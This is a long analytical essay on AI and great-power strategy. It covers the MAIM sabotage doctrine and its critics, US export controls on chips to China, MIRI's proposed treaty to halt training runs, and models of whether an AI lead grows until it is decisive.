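Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate. MAIM requires both sides to keep a first strike ready. Its proponents could fairly answer that they, too, rely on mutual vulnerability and want the attack never to happen. But a strike under MAIM would be triggered by a judgment about how a rival's research program is going, while nuclear retaliation would have been triggered by an enemy attack, which is hard to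 mistake for anything else.

### Pledges and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with the two governments formally pledging not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would make this official doctrine, be open about its posture and show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that nobody would think it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could also work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

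A pledge not to attack has the same weakness as a claim that an attack was meant only to cause delay, since a state planning a strike would sign it too. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and the rest of the proposal tries to make trust less necessary. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI programs abroad and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would hide, disperse and defend important sites and prepare to operate through disruption, so that its AI infrastructure and society would be hard to cripple. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

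In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who also worked on the original critique, develop a related idea. They propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win or slow the race to AGI. This would let it avoid disaster whatever course the technology took and keep its options open afterwards.

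Both proposals have the advantage of not requiring B to work out what A wants. If B can lose several data centers and carry on, a mistaken guess about A's aims does it much less harm, and it can wait for better evidence. In the earlier calculation, this resilience raises the threshold at which B has to respond.

They also have a weakness, because A has to watch B become harder to stop. MAIM's proponents regard dispersed and fortified data centers as a warning sign, and a state that is working to counter its rival's weapons may look like it is trying to escape deterrence. Mazarr's answer depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and that its effects will take years to work through factories and laboratories. No single moment would then give anyone absolute power, so A could tolerate being unable to stop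 B.

That forecast may be right, but leaders also have to believe it. Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive shift, but that this could change. Bessent's remarks suggest that it had begun to change in Washington by September 2026, at least in public.

### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Defenders of MAIM can answer most of these criticisms by saying that governments already fear a rival will use AI to take over, and may attack with or without a doctrine. On this view, the hair-trigger balance RAND describes comes from the race itself, and abolishing the doctrine would only remove the escalation ladder and red lines that might help the target understand an attack.

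Work outside the MAIM debate offers some support for this. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence would itself raise the risk of great-power war, according to a summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. In RAND's own exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, even though carrying them out would mean cutting short the US government's normal procedures. The participants weren't risking their own cities, but the belief in a first-mover advantage still seems to explain much of their willingness to escalate.

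The reply is right about where the fear comes from, but it doesn't show that a doctrine is harmless. An agreed red line changes what B can infer from an attack. If B has crossed the line, a strike is roughly what a defensive A would do, and B's belief in a bid for dominance rises only from 30% to 34%, as in the table. If B has stayed well behind the line, a defensive A would almost never strike. If that probability is 0.05, B's belief jumps to 84%. So MAIM could make a well-aimed attack easier to interpret as limited, while making a mistaken one look much worse. Which effect matters more depends on how often A would be mistaken, and therefore on the quality of A's intelligence.

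### How China interpreted American chip controls

No great power has bombed another's AI program, but the United States has spent four years slowing China's by other means while describing its aims as limited. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes what followed. Washington widened the list of controlled chips and changed the performance thresholds, then extended the restrictions to many more Chinese companies across the semiconductor supply chain. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using restricted chips anywhere in the world. The Trump administration withdrew it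 in May 2025 but planned a replacement with much the same purpose.

American officials did not describe the purpose of the controls consistently. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls by citing weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. In April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the aim was not to gain a competitive economic advantage, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, denied that the controls were a "technology blockade". But in September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. An analyst in Beijing could find official statements to support the view that the aim was security or the view that it was a permanent lead.

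China's government took the less charitable view of US export controls. In October 2022 its foreign ministry said Washington was abusing them to preserve its technological hegemony, and the following March Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". The language has changed little since. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports the ministry's response to American accusations about the theft of AI companies' intellectual property.

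Skeptics can argue that if licensing rules look like a bid for hegemony, missiles certainly will. The controls also give B a reason to doubt that a limited measure will stay limited, because Nvidia designed a chip to fit under the threshold and Washington then stopped its sale. Even a concession did not reassure China. When the United States decided in July 2025 to let the H20 back into China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the chip.

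One reason for caution, though, is that the foreign ministry uses nearly the same language whatever the offense. In Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026), a spokesperson called some American officials' social media posts "blatant tech-bullying and unilateral coercion". If posts and export bans attract nearly the same words, outsiders can infer little from the wording about what Chinese leaders believe, just as B can infer little from A's assurances.

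The second is that China's actions were measured. It restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and it invested in making its own chips. A government can think that its rival wants to hold it down forever and still respond proportionately. It might not do so after an attack that killed people on its soil.

Chinese statements about cyberattacks are closer to the case of A and B. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng 2026) reports the foreign ministry's charge that the US National Security Agency attacked the center that keeps China's official time. The ministry said this was part of a pattern of planting capabilities in critical infrastructure for "potential large-scale destructive operations in the future". It was responding to American accusations of Chinese hacking, so it had good reason to make the countercharge sound serious, and Washington says much the same about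 Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. But if Beijing means what it says, it would take a hidden intrusion as preparation for something much larger, even though MAIM's ladder begins with covert sabotage because that is supposed to be the mildest step.

### A think-tank report and a threat of war

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Much of the report is cautious. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that China may never pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does. He recommends diplomatic channels with China and a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal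 the technology if China gets it first.

The options for intervention attracted far more attention than the caution. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility of bombing data centers with conventional weapons. Stokes thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Chinese-language site 华侨网, Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The options included preventive strikes before China had AGI, and Stokes conceded that such action could drag the two countries into all-out war.

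Hu, a retired editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, answered in 凤凰网 on September 4 that if the United States carried out such an attack, China should treat it as a declaration of war. China should respond, Hu wrote, with conventional missile strikes on American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and on targets in the United States. Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. The response placed Stokes in a circle willing to do anything to preserve American hegemony, and didn't mention the possibility that a strike might be meant only to buy time.

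Neither writer speaks for a government. Hu acknowledged in a later column that a think-tank report isn't American policy, though he thought it showed what America's strategic elite wanted. Stokes's proposal also has critics in Washington, including William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might someday use them.

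The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the report. On September 9, reporters asked the foreign ministry about a different matter, the American accusation that Chinese companies had copied American AI models. *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for more cooperation on AI. The two governments were then preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, and the talks gave both a reason to avoid the topic. Hu offers another explanation, that officials on either side don't discuss such showdowns openly. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they would conclude if an attack came.

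Hu's threat is also weak evidence of what Beijing would believe. By Hu's account, the United States might risk an attack if it judged that China wouldn't hit back, and the threat is meant to make the idea unthinkable. A potential target gains by insisting beforehand that it would treat any attack as war, whatever it privately expects to believe. Once a strike has happened, it might prefer to describe the attack in a way that left it free not to fight. Beijing still has that choice because the threat came from a retired editor. Backing down would be much harder if the foreign ministry had made the threat.

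## The case that force is acceptable only to enforce a limit binding every state

MAIM's proponents and its critics at RAND mostly consider a state that attacks because its rival is about to get ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fears instead that superintelligence will kill everyone, including the people who build it. If that is the danger, a state cannot justify slowing a rival's program while continuing its own, and it may use force only to defend a limit that it also obeys.

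Yudkowsky made this argument in Time in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He had refused to sign because the letter asked for too little; he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. If the United States moved first, he added, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

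Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the policy put a hypothetical danger ahead of a nuclear war it might cause. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons. The attack would be conventional, and the nuclear risk lay in how the target might respond. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares the force he proposes to the force behind tax law, which people can predict and avoid by paying. Coercion needs to assure people that they will not be harmed if they obey, and force of this kind does so.

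### Shared danger and rival advantage

Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. A government that fears this has different reasons to attack than one that fears its rival's success, and it should behave differently.

| | A fears B's advantage | A fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | B's superintelligence | Anyone's superintelligence, including A's own |
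| A's own program | Continues, perhaps faster | Stops at the same limit |
| An ally that crosses the limit | A probably tolerates it | A tries to stop it too |

A state that keeps training its own AI gains on its rival with every strike, whatever it intended. Suppose states A and B have equally advanced AI programs and no agreement to limit them. A strike that sets B back a year puts A a year ahead. Now suppose both have stopped at an agreed limit, but B secretly continues for six months. A strike that sets B back six months makes them level again. A could easily destroy more than B gained by cheating, so even a strike that enforces the limit may shift power, but it doesn't have to.

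A's stated reason is still only a statement. MIRI's Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that either fear could lead a state to sabotage its rivals, and a state seeking dominance would naturally cite the more respectable one. B learns much more if A had already halted its own program in a way that B could check. In the earlier illustration, B began with a 30% belief that A sought dominance, and half of limited-aims states but only one in twenty dominance-seekers would take a convincing step. Let that step be a halt. If B then breaks the limit, a limited-aims A might strike with probability 0.5 and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.6. B's belief after the strike would be

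(0.3 × 0.05 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05,

compared with 56% when A struck without any rule and kept its own data centers running.

### An international halt compared with threats of sabotage

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI: lightly regulated private development, much like today's; an American national project to win the race; a Threat of Sabotage regime, which resembles MAIM; and an international halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage. They rate both risks as low under a halt.

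They accept that threats of sabotage could slow AI without much cooperation. But they doubt that a regime built on such threats would be stable, because each state would have to detect a rival's secret advance and stop it before the rival built dangerous AI. They also argue that even a stable regime would leave the world exposed to loss of control. If the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither would seek dominance, they would have one less reason to hold back. Both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons, and either could lose control of it.

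That argument is sound if loss of control is a serious risk. The ratings for war are less persuasive, because the halt gets its low rating in a world where the great powers have already agreed, while the sabotage regime has to deal with governments that haven't. Barnett and Scher do list the difficulty of bringing about a halt among its drawbacks. They also think a sabotage regime could lead to a halt, since inspections that made sabotage threats more stable would be useful in both.

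### What the treaty would have to specify

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed such a treaty, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed enforcement procedure is in a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI. Member states would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, restrict research that could help developers get around the ban, and monitor all but small clusters of AI chips. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last until people could build superintelligence safely. That might take decades.

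Any member could accuse another of a breach. The accused would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the accuser could turn to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council could order an inspection, with access due within 24 hours. If it found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. The draft treats any unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so nobody would have to guess what the accused was trying to build.

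The plan is weak because the Council acts by consensus, so either great power could block an inspection of its own sites and presumably a finding against itself. Any member with credible evidence could also attack without waiting for the Council and face a review afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, then, the state that strikes would decide whether there had been a breach, just as it would under MAIM. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

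Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members could skip these in an emergency, and a government that expected superintelligence within weeks would surely call that an emergency. The attacker would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, though it could delay this for security reasons.

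The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and members could not use them to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims. In return, members would promise not to treat a proper enforcement action as aggression or retaliate against it. B would be agreeing in peacetime on how to interpret a future attack on itself. It might well break that promise, but its leaders could at least cite the promise if they wanted to explain to their public why they were not hitting back.

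Attacks would have to end once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped, once B had verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decided that the threat was over. B would therefore have a definite way to make the attacks stop. But each Council member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body, so an attacker on the Council might be able to delay the certification. The training limit would remain after the attacks ended. Enforcing it is denial, one of the four aims A might have, and the case for calling that aim limited depends on denying every state the same thing.

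### A state that never signed

Most treaties bind only the states that join them. On a forum copy of Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed a treaty. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

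Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor precedent for enforcing a limit that binds every state, because Israel was not enforcing a rule it obeyed. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel had stayed outside it and is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons of its own. The strike shows only that a state might use force to stop a rival's program, and the UN Security Council condemned it.

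The MIRI draft would allow force against nonmembers and former members, even though a state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters to leave. In a post about holdouts, MIRI's governance team expects force to be rare because the coalition would offer members access to computing and deny chips to everyone else. A group that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control most of what a holdout needed to make advanced chips. The hard cases would be states that already had many chips or stole them.

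Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea building an unmonitored data center with stolen chips. He would have diplomats tell North Korea that its actions terrified both the United States and China, and that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons if it did not shut it down. North Korea could hardly mistake a joint threat from Washington and Beijing for an American bid for dominance, but it might see two great powers protecting a shared monopoly. A nonmember would have no vote, no chips and no formal way to contest an accusation, so it would have to trust that the coalition was acting in good faith.

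### A state that doubts the danger

Many governments may never accept that superintelligence could escape control. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. As of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

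A state that doubts the danger can understand a strike without sharing A's fear, as long as it believes the fear is sincere. Yudkowsky argues that governments should state in advance what would make them attack, and that this would be just as important if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A skeptical Russia could then predict what its frightened neighbors would do and avoid a war.

However, it is easier to predict an attack than to believe the motive behind it. Suppose A thinks an illegal project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing it carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Measured by expected deaths, bombing is 20 times safer than waiting. If B thinks the project has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, bombing looks five times as dangerous as waiting. A's decision to bomb then makes little sense to B as a safety measure, so B's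 analysts will look for another explanation, and a bid for dominance is an obvious one.

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), suggest that a treaty might need little or no military enforcement. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the others do. If leaders understood the danger, the fear of provoking a conflict might be enough to make them comply. But then the states most likely to break the limit, and so to be attacked, are the ones that don't believe in the danger, and they are also the least likely to accept A's explanation.

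### An enforcer with most of the world's compute

Suppose A has 70% of the world's AI chips and B has 15%. The training limit is the same for both, but the MIRI draft lets states keep their chips and go on running existing models. A can therefore run nearly five times as much AI as B. If A broke the agreement, it could also finish a forbidden training run nearly five times as fast. Suppose B then cheats and A destroys a third of B's chips. A's advantage rises to seven to one, although A has obeyed the limit throughout.

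B would also want to know who could punish A for breaking the limit. B formally has the same right to attack A's data centers, but it may lack the means, and A's seat on the Council would protect A from a ruling against it. If only A can enforce the limit, A can stop complying whenever it chooses.

Some remedies would address this directly. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling data centers, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues describe switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and the option of moving important hardware to third countries, where others could seize it if its owner left the agreement. They leave these measures out of their draft, and they already list the loss of America's technological lead among the draft's drawbacks. (In 1946 the United States offered to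 give up its atomic monopoly under the Baruch Plan, but only once international controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused.) Yet a switch that B controlled would reassure B more than years of good behavior by A, because it would still work if A's next government changed its mind.

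## Does a lead in AI grow until it is decisive?

If leads in AI grow over time, losing a year to a strike by A could end B's chance of ever catching up, even though A only wanted to delay B by that year. A lead that kept growing would eventually become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist the state that holds it. If leads faded on their own, the lost year would be an expensive but temporary setback, and B would have much less to fear from a rival with most of the world's chips.

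### One delay on two growth paths

Suppose A is six months ahead when it strikes, and the strike sets B back 12 months. A is now 18 months ahead. Both programs follow the same path, so B always has the capability A had 18 months earlier. Capability here means something like effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for algorithms that achieve more with the same hardware.

On the first path, capability grows tenfold every year. A's original lead of half a year makes its AI 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as capable as B's. The strike lengthens the lead to 18 months and raises the ratio to 10^1.5, or about 32. This large increase happens only once, so five years later the ratio is still about 32 and B still reaches each level of capability 18 months after A.

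On the second path, growth accelerates. A's capability at time t is 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Nothing real does that, so the formula can describe only the approach to T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then six, then three. B is L months behind, so its capability is 1/(T − t + L), and the ratio between the two is

1 + L/(T − t).

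| Months before T | A's advantage with a 6-month lead | A's advantage with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 19 |

A year before T, A's advantage is smaller than it would be on the first path, and A's capability has doubled over the previous 12 months. That record would not look like an emergency. But a month before T, A's capability is 19 times B's, and a week before T it is nearly 80 times B's. B's leaders therefore have to decide what to do before they can see from the data which path they are on.

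In one respect the strike does less harm on the second path, where it multiplies A's advantage by less than three, compared with ten on the first. Even a six-month lead would have kept growing on the second path. But there the strike takes away B's chance to close the gap before the last few months, when closing it becomes very hard.

Neither ratio measures power directly. A model with 32 times the effective compute of a rival model might be a little better at most tasks, or it might be able to do something the rival can't do at all.

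### When the attacker was behind

If A trails by six months and wants only parity, it has to delay B by exactly six months. If the strike delays B by 12 months, A ends up six months ahead. On the first path, B's advantage of 3.2 becomes A's advantage of 3.2. On the second path, A pulls away instead of B. A now reaches its T first, and a month before it does, it is seven times as capable as B.

A can't calculate how long a delay would bring parity, because it doesn't know exactly how far behind it is and can only guess how quickly B will recover. If the delay is too short, A still faces a stronger rival, and has now angered it. So even if A sincerely wants parity, it has a reason to plan for more than parity, and B would see the same result if A wanted dominance. A could correct an overshoot by pausing until B caught up, if it were willing.

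### Would automated research accelerate?

Which path is more realistic depends mostly on what happens when AI takes over AI research. Better software would then act like a larger research staff, which would write still better software. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists summarize the balance between these two effects with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

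If an automated lab took 12 months to double its total research, the next doubling needs twice as much work. If r is 1, the lab's AI researchers have also become twice as productive, so the doubling takes 12 months again and growth is steady, as on the first path. If r is 1.2, they are 2.3 times as productive and the doubling takes about ten and a half months. At 1.9 it takes between six and seven months. At 0.8 it takes nearly 14, so growth slows. In that last case B stays the same number of months behind, but A's proportional advantage shrinks toward zero.

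Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

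Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a newer estimate that is closer to the dividing line. Tadepalli objects that the usual models let quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given quantity of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Otherwise, tasks that only people can do would hold everything up, or a fixed number of AI researchers would be spread over more and more tasks.

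Capability seems to be improving fast enough for growth to sustain itself, with estimated returns of 3.45 where 1 is needed. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, growth became self-sustaining in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The result depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

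Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. If they do, software alone wouldn't make A's lead grow explosively, which would help B. But hardware would limit how fast each side could do research, and A has just destroyed some of B's hardware.

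The feedback probably isn't strong enough to sustain itself yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that it would be if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities were worth about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A rough calculation from the last two years suggests that a point is worth less than that. But Chan and colleagues think newer systems are nearing the threshold. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development that AI does by itself, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

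AI companies hold most of the data that would settle whether a lead in AI grows until it is decisive. The governments of A and B could each demand this data from their own country's labs, but neither can easily see the other's. So A may know that its own research isn't accelerating and have no way to convince B.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A state might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) describes how the leader in AI might come to control more than 99% of world output by growing faster and faster, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

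Suppose A and B have economies of equal size that follow the formula for the second growth path, with B 18 months behind. A's output reaches 99 times B's between five and six days before T, when A's economy is doubling in less than three days. Software might improve that quickly, but nobody can pour concrete or open a mine in three days, even with excellent robots. An economy would probably hit physical limits well before the ratio reached 99.

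A much smaller ratio would still change B's position. If A's economy became seven times as large as B's, A could outspend B on everything, including weapons and chips. A's assurance that it will not exploit its lead would not rule this out, because A would only have let its own economy grow. B could remain unconquered and free to trade but still lose its standing as a power, which a limited aim is supposed to leave intact.

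### How followers catch up

Both formulas assume that B learns nothing from A, but followers have usually learned a great deal from leaders. They read published papers, download open models, and train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Some also steal. This makes it cheaper to follow than to lead. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use themselves. Sabotage would then be counterproductive for China, because it would slow the research its spies were trying to collect.

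If B can catch up by copying A, a strike's effect fades. Suppose B can always get within four months of A by copying. Then an 18-month gap is temporary, because once B has replaced its chips, it can skip much of the work that A did in the meantime.

However, B could lose its ways of copying the leader just when it most needed them. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, and a state in the middle of an intelligence recursion would have strong reasons to keep its best models to itself. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay expects spying to get harder too, because once AI does the research, no human employee knows the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. Delaney thinks a laggard might still be able to steal a model's weights deep into an intelligence explosion, but that China might be unable to compete even with the same models because it has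 less compute to run them on.

### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese AI models are close to American ones, but China is far behind in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while trailing in total compute. A year later, according to an estimate by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four months. This lag is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but companies in both countries also have closed models, and American labs use their newest systems internally before releasing them.

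The best recent evidence on chips comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the campus's power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were likely to be inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take Horinger about 43 days and Colossus 2 about three, if both used their chips equally well. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind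 until at least 2028.

Two sites can't represent two countries, but production figures support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows.

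China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States, although these totals include data centers that don't run AI.

China can be only four months behind in models despite having far fewer chips, because copying a method takes far less hardware than discovering it. If AI systems did the research, though, chips would determine how many researchers each country had. The United States could run 1.4 million copies of an AI researcher on Colossus 2, while China could run 100,000 copies of the same model at Horinger. The small gap in models could therefore be a poor guide to what would happen once AI systems were improving AI. China would also have reason to treat a strike on its chips as more serious than the United States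 would treat an equal loss, because China has fewer to lose.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Even a lead of 80 to 1 might not be decisive against a nuclear power. James Fearon argues this in Kreps and colleagues, and means the argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, Fearon writes, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of America's population, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to coerce it into giving up its weapons. The stronger side usually wins a war between ordinary armies, but a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win even if it has fewer tanks.

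To escape this, A would need either a first strike that destroyed all of B's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would depend on thousands of steps that A could never rehearse together. If B had 100 launchers and A had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, A would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per launcher, that chance would rise to about 90%, leaving about one chance in ten that B could hit back. A also couldn't be sure whether its chance per launcher was 99% or 99.9%.

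B could also make its nuclear forces harder to find and disable. Fearon suggests using decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and choosing the forces' movements by something like a coin toss, which no intelligence could predict without more information. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough to protect A, because B could smuggle small nuclear devices into A's territory or send them by undersea drone.

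Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds reasons to doubt that superior intelligence wins ordinary wars easily. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was brilliant, but it was a gamble that could have ended with the German army encircled. Even a perfect strategist's best gamble could fail. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. And the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons that had little to do with a lack of military power.

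Nuclear weapons would be hard for a state that wants conquest to overcome, but this part of the argument depends on B having time to adapt. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as they are deployed today, and that the rush to restore them could be dangerous. Submarines take years to build, while on the second growth path A's methods for finding them might improve in weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.

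Nuclear weapons also protect only some of what B stands to lose. They can keep B's government in power and foreign armies out, as they do for North Korea, but they can't make B a great power. Delaney's definition of disempowerment includes China ceasing to be a great power, even if the Communist Party still rules. By that standard, B could still lose what its leaders care about even if Fearon is right about war.

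### Why the effects might come slowly

A lead in the laboratory adds to a state's power only when people put it to use. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be uneven. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are so complex that even vast intelligence would not bring proportionate gains, so neither side would face a rival that was ahead in everything. CNAS adds that AGI has to do valuable work at a lower cost than the alternatives before it makes a state stronger.

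In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients won't benefit until the drugs pass clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which classes AI with electricity and the internet.

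If they are right, an 18-month lead matters much less. A would have better models, but its hospitals, factories and armed forces would still be learning to use the previous ones, and B could keep up by using its own models better.

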